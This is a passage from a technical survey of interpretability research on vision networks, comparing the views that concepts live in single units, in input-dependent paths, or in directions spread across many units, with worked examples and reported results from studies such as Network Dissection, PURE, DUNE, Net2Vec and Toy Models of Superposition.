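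They also found that some units changed concept when the task changed. After they retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, a unit that had detected white dogs detected waterfalls, and two other dog units detected horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. But 139 of the 256 units kept their old concept, and all but eight of the 117 that changed took on a concept similar to the old one in shape, texture, colour or type of object. What a unit detects after retraining therefore depends on what it detected before as well as on the new task.

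The effect of batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training, is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Adding it to the scene-trained AlexNet greatly reduced the number of detectors but changed accuracy only from 50.0% to 50.5%. Two networks can evidently perform the same task about equally well with very different numbers of detectors. The task may require information about beds without requiring it to be in one unit, because later layers can also use information spread across a combination of units. The hypothesis is thus better at predicting which concepts a network will represent than at explaining why a concept should have its own unit.

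### Curve detectors and *Zoom In*

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues studied a few units of InceptionV1 in great detail instead of counting detectors across whole layers. They argue that features are the fundamental parts of a neural network, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. They define a feature as a direction, or a weighted combination of the units in a layer, but often find it most useful to treat a single unit as the feature. This makes their version of the view more flexible than the "bag of words".

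Olah and colleagues' main example is a family of units in an early layer that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation. They give seven arguments that these units detect curves.

| Evidence | Result | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated to activate the unit | They contain curves | Curves cause the response, and do not merely accompany its cause |
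| Photographs from ImageNet | Strong responses go with good curves, moderate ones with imperfect or tilted curves | The label also fits weaker responses |
| Artificial curves | The unit responds near its own orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners | Similar shapes do not explain the response |
| Rotated photographs | As one unit's response fades, that of the next unit rises | The units detect one shape at different angles |
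| Weights into the unit | Connections from earlier curve units are themselves arranged in a curve | The weights show how the unit detects curves |
| Connections to later units | Units for circles and spirals use the curve units | Curve detection has a role in the network |
| Weights set by hand | The rebuilt units behave much like the originals | The explanation is complete enough to reproduce most of the behaviour |

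Together, these tests provide much stronger evidence than a list of top images. The first four cover what activates the unit, and the others cover how the network produces and uses the response. Olah and colleagues accept that a curve unit might also respond, rarely or weakly, to something else. They report similar support for an unexpected kind of unit that detects boundaries between fine and coarse detail. Some of the tests take much more work for complex concepts such as dog heads, so the evidence is most complete for simple shapes in early layers.

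There is less evidence for the claim that features recur across models. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a ResNet, and in models trained on scenes, but they call this evidence "anecdotal". They point out that units in two networks can respond similarly but detect different things. For example, one might detect fur and the other dogs' bodies. Later studies match units between networks systematically.

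*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) found curve orientations that no single unit covers, although Olah and colleagues had written that the family of curve detectors covers every orientation. The paper used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large set. Some of the features closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to curves at the missing orientations, which the network represented only across several units.

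In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of directions that work together. They found one continuous structure for curves in InceptionV1, in which position corresponds to properties of the curve. On their account, the well-known curve detectors all read from this structure. This is compatible with each unit responding to curves at its own angle, as the seven arguments indicate. But it challenges the idea that the individual unit is the basic part, because the separate detectors may be samples of a single representation.

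### Units in CLIP that respond to pictures and words

The units described so far respond to how something looks. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found more abstract units in CLIP's image encoder. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". A person-detecting unit in InceptionV1, by contrast, responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn faces or text. Other CLIP units respond to an emotion, a region of the world, a holiday or a style of art. This fits the hypothesis about tasks, because matching a photograph of a politician to its caption often requires knowing who the politician is.

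Goh and colleagues checked 50 units from the last convolutional layer of one CLIP model, relying on the images and words that activated each unit most. They judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, and could not interpret the remaining 6%. With a sample this small, the true share of interpretable units could be between 64% and 88%.

Goh and colleagues also looked at weaker responses for a few units. They labelled about 650 images that activated a "Donald Trump" unit to different degrees. Among images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump. The unit responded less strongly to close associates such as Mike Pence, so the researchers compare such units to topics rather than to detectors of one person. An "East Africa" unit responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. A label based only on those images would miss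 its medium responses, which are far more common and seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity.

Small groups of CLIP units carry a surprising amount of information. A simple classifier that used an average of only three units per ImageNet class ranked the right class in its top five for 56.4% of images. That is poor by the standards of 2021, but random guessing among 1,000 classes would achieve 0.5%. OpenAI, which did the work, also reports that activating a "finance" unit can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The unit responds to the string "$$$" as well as to piggy banks, so writing on an image can alone mislead the model.

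The same research found that CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of units, rather than a unit for each person. CLIP can often tell that a photograph comes from San Francisco, but the researchers could not find a unit for the city, or a simple combination such as "California" and "city" that represents it.

### What the view does and does not claim

These studies differ in how much they claim for single units, but a defender of the view has to accept at least the following:

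1. Some units respond mainly to one concept that people can name, across varied images and not just the few that activate the unit most.
2. Training produces this match, so arbitrary mixtures of units should match concepts less often. A test that rotates a layer's activations examines this.
3. The network uses the match, so removing a detector should harm the answers that depend on its concept, which ablation can check.

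The view allows for polysemantic units, such as the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues treat these units as a major obstacle to understanding networks, but not as a refutation of the view. None of the studies includes a threshold for how many polysemantic units would refute it, so it is hard to refute by counting them. A few good detectors are enough to show that single units can represent concepts, but explaining a whole network unit by unit would require a much larger share of its units to be good detectors.

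The view also doesn't require each concept to have exactly one unit. Several units can detect the same concept, as with buildings in the scene network, and some concepts can have no unit, as with San Francisco in CLIP. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues describe objects as a distributed code for scenes, since the same object can help to identify several types of room. A concept can therefore have its own unit while the concepts built from it are represented across many units.

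The evidence comes from convolutional networks from 2012 to 2021, and the view does not require later networks or vision transformers to have the same proportions of concept detectors. It could also hold if different models have different units. Olah and colleagues say their approach could still work in that case, though researchers might have to concentrate on a few important models and study each separately.

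## The view that a unit's concept depends on its path

The InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs has no single correct label. In any one photograph, the earlier layers usually show which of these activated it, because a cat and a car excite different units there. On this basis, the path view holds that the unit represents "cat" when it belongs to a path that processes a cat and "car" when it belongs to a path that processes a car.

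Researchers studying this view first looked at whole paths, asking which units matter for an image and whether similar images share those units. They began testing the claim about individual units only in 2024, by separating the different inputs that drive a single unit.

### Distillation Guided Routing

Wang and colleagues find the path for an image by testing how many of a network's channels they can turn down without changing its answer. Their method, Distillation Guided Routing, keeps the network's weights fixed and learns a control gate λ for each channel. A gate of 0 removes the channel, a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged and a gate of 1.2 amplifies it by a fifth.

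Suppose the full network gives the classes probabilities p₁, p₂, … and the gated network gives them q₁, q₂, …. The gates should minimise

loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ + γ Σ λ, with every λ ≥ 0

The first term is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, which is lowest when they are equal. Because the target is the network's own output and not the true class, the method can also find the path behind a wrong answer. The second term adds up all the gates, so each open gate raises the loss. With γ = 0.05, closing a gate from 1 to 0 lowers this term by 0.05, so a channel is worth keeping only if removing it would raise the cross-entropy by more than that.

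Wang and colleagues rule out negative gates because they would reverse a channel's sign and give the next layer values it never normally receives. They let gates rise above 1, up to a limit of 10, so that the remaining channels can compensate for the removed ones.

For one image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the image through the full network and record its class probabilities.
2. Set every gate to 1.
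3. Take 30 steps of gradient descent, each of which changes all the gates slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After each step, reset any negative gate to 0.
4. Look at the steps after which the network's top class was still the original one, and keep the gates from the step with the lowest loss. If there is no such step, leave all the gates at 1.

The critical channels are those whose gates end above 0. A single vector describes the path by listing the gates of all layers in order, which takes about 4,000 numbers for VGG-16. The vector shows both which channels are critical and how much weight each one has.

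On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the average path through VGG-16 contained 13.5% of the channels, or about 570. Top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first choice is right, stayed at 70.79% because the procedure rejects any gates that change the first choice. Top-5 accuracy, which the procedure does not hold fixed, fell only from 89.99% to 88.54%. Two simpler methods removed the channels with the smallest weights or the weakest activations, 2% at a time, and still had about 89% of the channels when the first choice changed. These are weak baselines, since they stop at the first such change and cannot amplify the channels that remain.

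Wang and colleagues also switched off critical channels in the original network, without gates. Switching off the 1% with the largest gates, about six channels per image, cut top-1 accuracy by about 34 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by 27. Switching off all the critical channels brought accuracy close to zero. The network's answer for one image can therefore depend heavily on a few channels.

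### What images with similar paths have in common

The claim that "semantic concepts" appear on the paths comes from comparing gate vectors. Wang and colleagues grouped images by their gates in one layer at a time, then measured whether each group contained mostly one ImageNet class and whether each class fell mostly into one group. Both scores tended to improve with depth across the 13 convolutional layers.

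Some of this improvement is to be expected, because the gates learn to reproduce class probabilities. To make an adversarial image, Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a tabby cat, too slightly for people to see, until VGG-16 classified it as a car wheel. In early layers, the gates for the altered picture resembled those for the original, but in deeper layers they resembled the gates for real car wheels. The deep part of a path evidently reflects the network's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

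Groups within one class are more informative because the class cannot explain them. Among photographs of tench, a kind of fish, one group showed the fish lying horizontally, seen from the side, and another showed crouching anglers holding their catch. A third contained difficult pictures, including a rotated one. Among photographs of bald eagles, one group showed heads in close-up and another showed single perched birds against a clear background. Gate vectors therefore contain information about pose and layout as well as class.

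To check this more widely, Wang and colleagues grouped the images of 100 random classes in different ways and asked four online workers per class which grouping looked more consistent. The workers preferred groups based on paths to groups based on the activations of pool5, VGG-16's last pooling layer, by 52% to 22%, while 26% saw no difference. This comparison gives the paths an advantage, because they cover every layer and the activations come from only one. Against the Feedback Network, an earlier method that learns a gate for every neuron rather than every channel, the paths were preferred by 38% to 35%, with 27% seeing no difference. With 400 votes, a gap of three points could easily be chance. The paths are shorter, though, at about 4,000 numbers against the Feedback Network's 13 million.

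Wang and colleagues labelled no individual units, so their results have more than one possible explanation. Photographs of cars might have similar gate vectors because they share a wheel channel, or because they share forty channels that each respond to a different mixture of things. The groups would look the same in both cases. The experiments establish that patterns of units track categories and layouts, which doesn't require any unit to have a fixed concept.

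A pattern can also match a category for the wrong reason. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, trained a small network to tell cats from dogs after adding a red patch to 90% of the cat pictures and a blue patch to 90% of the dog pictures. They sorted the activations at each of four layers into two or three clusters and defined a path differently, as the sequence of clusters an image fell into. One path contained 4,578 images, of which 4,526 were dogs, so by class alone it looked like a dog path. But 4,576 of the images had a blue patch, and when the researchers assigned the colours at random, the network's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%. The network had learned the colours, and the path grouped images by colour too. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe their paths as evidence of correlation, not cause.

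*Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (Lyu, Pang and Wang, 2024) traces single pixels through VGG-16 and reports a similar link between paths and categories. The main paths of images from one category were more alike than those of images from different categories. The networks classified only handwritten digits and tiny photographs in ten categories. The algorithm also confines the paths to channels important for classification, which makes such similarity more likely.

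Differences between paths are just as hard to interpret, because different circuits can carry out the same computation. In language models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and Dutta, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of words, using words of different frequencies. The circuits differed in structure but performed the same computation. In all but the smallest of five models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with words of the same frequency also produced different circuits, so some of the variation came from the search itself. Likewise, two photographs of cars might have different routing paths only because the method happened to keep different but equivalent sets of channels.

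### Paths through inactive units

Khakzar and colleagues object to how Wang and colleagues choose a path. Any search for a small set of units that reproduces the full network's output can select units that did not contribute to the original response.

Suppose a unit's output is max(0, 2a − 3b), where a and b are the activations of two earlier units, and both equal 1. The sum is −1, so the unit is inactive. If a pruning method removes b, the sum becomes 2 and the unit becomes active. The pruned network may then reach the original answer using a unit that was inactive when the full network processed the image. A pruning rule that only requires the same output cannot prevent this.

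Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad pruning algorithm to show an extreme case. It follows the logic of pruning by removing the unit with the least effect on the output at each step, but it removes only active units. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs until 10% of the units remained. About 69% of the remaining units had been inactive in the full network.

Distillation Guided Routing did much better under the same test. When the gates started at 1, as in the original research, about 8% of the selected units had been inactive. When they started at random values between 0 and 1, the paths matched the units that had been active less closely. Wang and colleagues had not discussed the starting value, and Khakzar and colleagues suggest that it explains why the original paths looked meaningful. Their objection therefore counts more against the pruning criterion than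 against the paths that Wang and colleagues found with it.

As a replacement, they score each unit by its contribution to the output, meaning roughly how much the output would change if the unit's activation were zero. Testing every unit separately would take too long, so they use two approximations. If a is the unit's activation and Φ is the network's output for the class in question, the simpler score is

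c = |a × ∂Φ/∂a|

The derivative gives the effect of a very small change in the unit, and multiplying by a extends this to the unit's whole activation. This works badly if the effect levels off. Suppose Φ rises by 1 for each unit of activation until a = 2, then stays flat. For a = 4 the derivative is zero, so the score is zero, although removing the unit would lower Φ by 2. The other score avoids this by averaging the derivative as the activation rises from zero to its actual value:

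c = a × ∫₀¹ ∂Φ(αa)/∂a dα

In the example, the average derivative is 0.5 and the score is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is correct. In practice, the calculation takes 50 steps. The path consists of the units with the highest scores anywhere in the network.

Both formulas multiply by a, so an inactive unit always scores zero and cannot be on a path. This settles the objection by definition. It also assumes that a unit's inactivity never matters, which is debatable because a network may classify an animal as a cat partly because a unit that would have counted against "cat" stayed inactive.

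To see what the selected units respond to, Khakzar and colleagues took the highest-ranked unit of each path in the last convolutional layer for a photograph of a bird, and generated an image that strongly activates it. Both contribution scores ranked a unit for the bird's eye highest. Distillation Guided Routing, with gates starting at 1, ranked a unit related to feathers highest. The top units from the other pruning methods produced patterns unrelated to birds. They also generated images to maximise the network's response to a photograph of figs while using only 2% of its units. The contribution paths produced recognisable figs, while most of the pruning paths produced something like noise.

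These examples connect paths to nameable concepts, but they fit the single-unit view equally well. They give no evidence that the eye unit would respond to something other than eyes on a different path. The path identifies which units matter, but each unit's concept may be the same on every path. The larger experiments in the paper don't decide between the views either. They test whether the paths can be used to find the pixels that matter for the answer, for example by deleting those pixels, retraining the network and measuring the loss of accuracy.

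A neuron's contribution score can also hide opposing effects. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, score individual chains that pass through one neuron in each layer. They define the scores so that the total across all chains exactly equals the change in the output from a baseline, such as a blank input. A neuron's contribution is the sum of the scores of every chain that runs through it, some positive and some negative.

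In a small network for handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found a neuron in the first hidden layer that responded strongly to pictures of a 3 but added very little to the score for "3". 128 × 128 = 16,384 chains of connections lead from this neuron to each output. For pictures of a 3, the chains were about as strong as in cases where the neuron had a large effect, but the positive and negative ones cancelled. Ranking neurons by net contribution would therefore leave this one off the path, even though it was active and strongly connected to the answer. The number of chains grows exponentially with depth, so they use a search that finds the strongest ones without listing the rest. They tested it on a 12-layer network with about 10²⁸ chains.

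### PURE: separating a unit's concepts by their causes

The path view's distinctive claim is that the same unit can represent different concepts on different paths. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) tested a similar claim in *PURE*. They assume that each concept a polysemantic unit responds to has its own circuit in the lower layers, and that these circuits meet at the unit. If so, the lower-layer units that drive it should differ between concepts.

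Take a unit that adds up the activations of an earlier fur unit and an earlier stripe unit. A picture of a dog and a picture of a maze might both give it an activation of 5. The activation alone cannot tell the pictures apart, but the contributions behind it can, since they are (5, 0) for the dog and (0, 5) for the maze. In general, the contribution of earlier unit i to the activation Aₖ of unit k is

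Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

PURE uses these contributions in four steps:

1. Find the 100 images that activate the unit most.
2. For each image, calculate the contribution of every unit in the layer below.
3. Sort the resulting lists of contributions into clusters, normally two. Each cluster counts as a "virtual" unit.
4. For any new image, calculate the contributions and assign the image to the nearest cluster.

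In the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, PURE separated lipstick from boars, printed letters from orcas, and badgers from the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. For a broader test, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that had activated the unit and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. Crops should be similar within a cluster and different between clusters. PURE's clusters did better on both counts than those of an earlier method that sorts images by the activations of the whole layer. They scored nearly as well as clusters made with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, which sorted the crops directly by appearance.

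Contributions may work better than activations because they are less affected by objects that have little to do with why a unit is active. For example, one unit in a ResNet-101 responded to vegetation on the horizon, in pictures that might also contain an airplane or a boat. These objects change the layer's activations, but the unit's contributions stay much the same.

Dreyer and colleagues estimate that a few hundred of the 2,048 units in the ResNet-50 layer are clearly polysemantic. Splitting most of the others only produced two groups of pictures that resembled each other. So among the images that activate it most, the typical unit in this layer responded to much the same thing whatever path led to it. This is a problem for any version of the path view that says units have no concepts of their own, although weaker responses might include more concepts.

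The test also depends on how CLIP groups images. One unit seemed to respond to triangular shapes, both in the ears of a dog and in the blades of a toy windmill. If the unit detects triangles, it has only one concept, even though CLIP placed dogs and windmills in separate groups. Dreyer and colleagues raise this problem but did not ask people to judge the clusters. They also considered only the layer directly below each unit, not its full path back to the image.

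### Rewiring a channel into several

PURE's virtual units exist only in the analysis, so a researcher cannot switch one off or generate an image that activates it. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) divide the units in the network itself.

Their method starts with channels that matter for two classes. A channel matters for a class if it accounts for more than 3% of the class score in at least three quarters of that class's training images. For each of the two classes, the method averages the contributions that the channel receives from the layer below. Two breeds of dog would probably produce similar averages, because the channel detects something they share. The method treats the channel as polysemantic if the cosine similarity of the two averages is below 0.5 (1 means they have the same direction).

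Channel 1660 of a ResNet-50 mattered for both digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.47. To divide it, call the input from earlier channels linked mainly to clocks A, the input from those linked mainly to cauliflowers B, and everything else S. The original channel computes A + B + S. Hesse and colleagues replace it with three channels:

- a clock channel, which computes A + S
- a cauliflower channel, which computes B + S
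- a residual channel, which computes S and which the next step subtracts

Together they give (A + S) + (B + S) − S = A + B + S, so the rest of the network receives the same input as before and its predictions do not change.

On new images of clocks, the clock channel behaved much like the original channel, while the cauliflower channel hardly responded. The reverse was true for cauliflowers. Images generated to activate each channel also looked more distinct, although traces of cauliflower remained in those for the clock channel. Hesse and colleagues then divided every channel in the layer that met their definition. The table gives the new channels' average activation as a percentage of the original channel's.

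| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that different inputs drive such a channel for different classes, but weaker evidence that each new channel responds to a single concept. The program chooses how sharply to divide the inputs by looking for the best separation between two classes in the training images, so the table shows only that the separation carries over to new images of those two classes. The new clock channel could still respond to unrelated things in the other 998 classes. The method also needs class labels and divides a channel between only two concepts at a time, and Hesse and colleagues chose its thresholds by hand.

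*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for class labels. Its program finds the image regions that activate a unit most and clusters the contributions behind them, letting the data determine the number of clusters. It then divides each of the unit's incoming weights among new subunits. If an input matters mainly for one cluster, that cluster's subunit receives the whole weight. If no cluster or group of clusters stands out, all the subunits share the weight equally. The subunits always add up to the original unit.

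Bağcı and colleagues applied DUNE to DINOv2, a vision transformer, splitting its units into eight times as many subunits. A score for how similar a unit's top images were rose from 36.2 to 64.9. The best sparse autoencoder they tested scored 56.9 and lowered classification accuracy from 84.3% to 82.9%, whereas DUNE left accuracy unchanged. Some increase in the similarity score is almost automatic, because smaller groups of images tend to be more alike. A more demanding measure, which uses a single concept to predict a unit's activation across all the test images, rose from 10.5 to 34.1. This measure includes weaker responses, so the increase suggests that the contributions separate more than just the images with the strongest responses.

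Suppressing subunits could also change a model's behaviour selectively. In a captioning model, Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the subunits that most supported the answer "yes" to a question such as whether the image contained a cake. The caption then no longer mentioned the cake, and it kept more of its other content than when they suppressed original units or autoencoder features. However, DUNE divides each unit separately, so several units may produce subunits for the same concept. Many subunits also have weak or negative activations on images unrelated to their concept. *MonoQPM* (2026) uses the separated concepts directly for prediction.

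### NeurFlow: a circuit of labelled groups

Splitting a unit takes account only of the layer below it. Two methods from 2025 follow concepts through several layers.

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) builds one circuit for each class. It defines a unit's concept as the 50 patches from images of that class that activate the unit most. A unit's "core concept neurons" are the small set of units in the layer below, usually 16, whose removal would change those 50 patches the most. If removing a set replaces 40 of the 50 patches, that set largely determines the concept. Testing every set is impossible, so the method ranks the units in the layer below by integrated gradients, the averaging approach that Khakzar and colleagues also use, and takes the top 16.

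The program starts at the class output and works backwards, finding the core units for each core unit it has already found. Because a unit can be polysemantic, the program also sorts each unit's patches into clusters by similarity. It then groups units that have similar clusters, and one unit can belong to several groups. Finally, GPT-4o labels each group of units from its patches. The resulting diagram shows connections between labelled groups rather than single units.

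Cao and colleagues tested NeurFlow's choice of core units in ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. Across 50 classes, removing core units lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of random units. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, removing the core units reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing random units had little effect. Keeping only the core units also preserved much more accuracy than keeping only random ones. The core units overlapped heavily with those selected by Khakzar and colleagues' simpler contribution score. This is reassuring because NeurFlow selects units for their effect on other units rather than on the final answer. However, random units are a weak comparison, because most units matter little for any given class.

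Cao and colleagues also tested the labels on a smaller scale. ResNet-50 sometimes misclassifies photographs of flowers as bees, and its circuit for "bee" contained groups for pink petals and green backgrounds as well as for bees. Removing the petal or background group changed the mistaken predictions to something other than "bee", while removing random units barely affected them. The images whose "bee" score fell most when they removed each group also contained petals or green backgrounds. For this class at least, the labels described what the groups contributed. However, the labels apply to groups, so the result supports the idea that concepts can be followed along a path but does not show that each unit on the path has a concept.

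### Granular Concept Circuits

NeurFlow begins with a class, so it mainly finds concepts that help the network recognise that class. Kwon, Lee and Choi, in *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), begin with an image and work forwards, looking for a separate circuit for each concept in it. Their starting points are units whose activation for the image is in the top 1% compared with other images. From each starting unit, the program adds a unit in the next layer if it passes two tests:

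- Sensitivity: setting the first unit to zero lowers the activation of the second considerably.
- Semantic flow: the two units share enough of their most activating images. If 20 of the first unit's top 50 are also in the second's top 50, the score is 20/50 = 0.4.

The units that pass become new starting points, and the search continues until it finds no more connections. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones that the researchers described as sky, flags and a clock. Given several photographs, the method can look for circuits they share. For example, photographs of tanks, minibuses and moving vans shared a circuit for wheels.

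In the main test, Kwon and colleagues removed all the units in an image's circuits and measured the network's output score, averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs. For comparison, they removed the same number of units at random, or only from outside the circuits.

| Network | Original score | Circuits removed | Random units removed | Units outside circuits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.2 | 6.4 | 15.7 | 16.1 |
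| ResNet-101 | 17.5 | 6.2 | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| VGG-19 | 20.9 | 12.9 | 19.0 | 19.9 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.3 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 15.9 |

The model's answer clearly depends on units in these circuits, although the gap is much smaller in MobileNetV3. Since the researchers removed all of an image's circuits together, these figures don't show whether the flag circuit affects only classifications that involve flags. In an example that comes closer to testing this, ResNet-50 had classified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Silencing a circuit related to soccer balls raised the score for "schipperke", and so did amplifying a circuit related to dark objects and the dog.

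In a study, 33 participants rated the circuits 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image and 4.0 for covering diverse concepts. More than 90% found the connections between units appropriate. Semantic flow makes this outcome more likely because the method accepts a connection only if the two units already respond to some of the same images. A circuit's apparent consistency across layers is therefore partly a result of the selection rule, and it cannot show how often concepts persist without this selection. Kwon and colleagues note that some strong connections remain hard to interpret and that one concept may be split among several circuits.

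### What the next layer receives

PURE and its successors show that a researcher can often tell which concept activated a unit from the unit's inputs. But the unit passes only its activation to the next layer, so if a dog and a maze both produce an activation of 5, the next layer receives a 5 in both cases. The difference can affect the network's output only if other units carry it.

Channel 1660, for example, is in the last convolutional layer, so its average activation goes directly into the class scores, and it supports both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". When the network correctly classifies a picture of a cauliflower, other channels in the same layer must make "cauliflower" score higher than "digital clock". The path explains why channel 1660 was active, but the network can use only the combination of channels, which is where concepts are located according to the distributed view.

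Paths play a more direct part in *mixture-of-experts* language models, where a router sends each token to only a few of the many small networks, called experts, in every layer. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) reports that single experts remain polysemantic, while sequences of experts across several layers group tokens by their function in the text, even across languages. That is close to what the path view predicts. But experts that the router doesn't select don't process the token, whereas in VGG-16 or ResNet-50 every channel processes every image, and which channels count as part of the path depends on a threshold that the researcher sets.

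## The view that concepts are spread over many units

If a single activation can have several causes, the next layer can distinguish them only by using other units as well. On the distributed view, a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. A single unit is also a direction, with every weight but one set to zero. The dispute is therefore about whether the directions that represent concepts correspond to individual units.

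### Random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned whether units deserve special attention at all. Let φ(x) be the list of a layer's activations for image x. Researchers who look up a unit's top images are finding the images with the highest value of

⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a vector of random numbers, so that each image's score became a random mixture of all the units.

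They first tried this on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The top images for one unit shared a rounded stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs for random directions also seemed to have something in common. They concluded that the semantic information is in the whole space of activations rather than in the individual units.

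The researchers judged the rows of pictures by eye and did not count how often a row had a theme. Zhou and colleagues later measured matches between units and labelled concepts, and found that randomly rotating the activations reduced those matches. Random directions might also look meaningful simply because a trained layer gives similar activations to similar images, so the images that score highest in almost any direction will tend to resemble each other. The experiment therefore gives more reason to distrust top images as evidence than to think that units are unimportant.

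### Net2Vec: the best combination for each concept

A well-chosen combination is a better test of the distributed view than a random one. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) searched for the best combination of channels for each concept and compared it with the best single channel. They argue that at least some concepts must share channels, because a layer usually has far fewer channels than a complex scene has concepts. For example, they tested the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, which has 256 channels, on 682 outlined concepts from Broden.

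Their method learns one weight per channel for each concept. At every position in the image, a channel counts as 1 if its activation is in its top 0.5% and as 0 otherwise. The prediction for that position is

M = σ(Σ wₖ · 1[Aₖ > Tₖ])

where Aₖ is the activation of channel k, Tₖ is its threshold, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The position belongs to the concept if M is above 0.5, which means that the weights of the active channels add up to more than zero. Suppose that the weights for "wheel" are 2 for a channel that responds to round shapes, 1 for metal and −2.5 for faces. A round metal patch scores 3 and counts as a wheel, while a round face scores −0.5 and does not. Training adjusts the weights to fit the outlines that people drew, and a separate set of images provides the final IoU.

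On average, combinations of channels segmented concepts two to four times as well as the best single channel in networks trained with labels, and five to six times as well in self-supervised networks. Self-supervised networks may therefore represent objects across more channels, which could be another reason Network Dissection found so few object detectors in them.

Combining only some of a layer's channels was enough. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, segmentation was best with about 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. When the task was only to tell whether a concept appeared in the image, performance on most categories stopped improving by about 50 channels.

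Part of the gain in segmentation comes from the threshold. As in Network Dissection, a single channel can mark only 0.5% of positions, but 16 channels together can mark up to 8%. The classification task has no threshold because it uses each channel's average activation. In the same layer, the combination still did at least as well as the best single channel for 88% of concepts, compared with 76% in segmentation. The concepts for which it did worse mostly had few training images or, in segmentation, covered less than 1% of the picture.

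These results show that a layer contains more information about a concept than its best single channel does. But Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights for combining channels from human labels, and later layers may combine the channels differently, so the network may not use this information.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that concepts share channels. One channel responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of channels were the best single match for at least 20 concepts each. Some sharing was unavoidable there, since there were about 11 concepts for every channel.

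The weights also reflect how concepts relate to each other. The weights for "dog" were most similar to those for "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81. Adding the weights for "grass" and "blue" and subtracting those for "green" gave a result closest to "sky", although the similarity was only 0.17. In the last layer, channels that matched a concept well on their own tended to get larger weights, and this correlation was significant for 82% of concepts. A concept can therefore be spread over many channels while a few of them contribute much more than the rest.

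### Polysemantic units and superposition

Some units have no obvious theme, unlike a channel that responds to the torsos of farm animals. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that attempts to generate an image that activates one unit in a fully connected layer kept producing a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Bağcı and colleagues show a unit in the last layer of DINOv2 that responds to dogs, violins and oceans.

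In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for such units. A layer with n units can have only n directions at right angles to each other, but it can have vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If a network gives each feature one of these nearly perpendicular directions, it can store more features than it has units. They call this superposition. It causes interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Interference does less harm when features are rare, because few are active at once.

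They tested this with a small network that receives five features, compresses them into two hidden numbers h, and tries to restore all five:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. What the network stored depended on how often each feature was absent:

| Each feature is absent | Features stored | Arrangement in the two dimensions |
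|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | At right angles; the network drops the other three |
| 80% of the time | 4 | Two pairs, with the features of each pair in opposite directions |
| 90% of the time | 5 | A pentagon |

A network can store two features in one hidden number, h = x₁ − x₂, and recover the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8, and the network recovers it perfectly. But (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3, which the network decodes as (0.3, 0). If each feature is present a tenth of the time, independently of the other, this error can occur in only 1% of inputs. If both are always present, the network does better to store just one. The ReLU is necessary because without it the network would decode the first input as (0.8, −0.8).

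The hidden number in this example is polysemantic because a high value means one feature and a low value means the other. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) states more generally that when a network has more features than neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several features.

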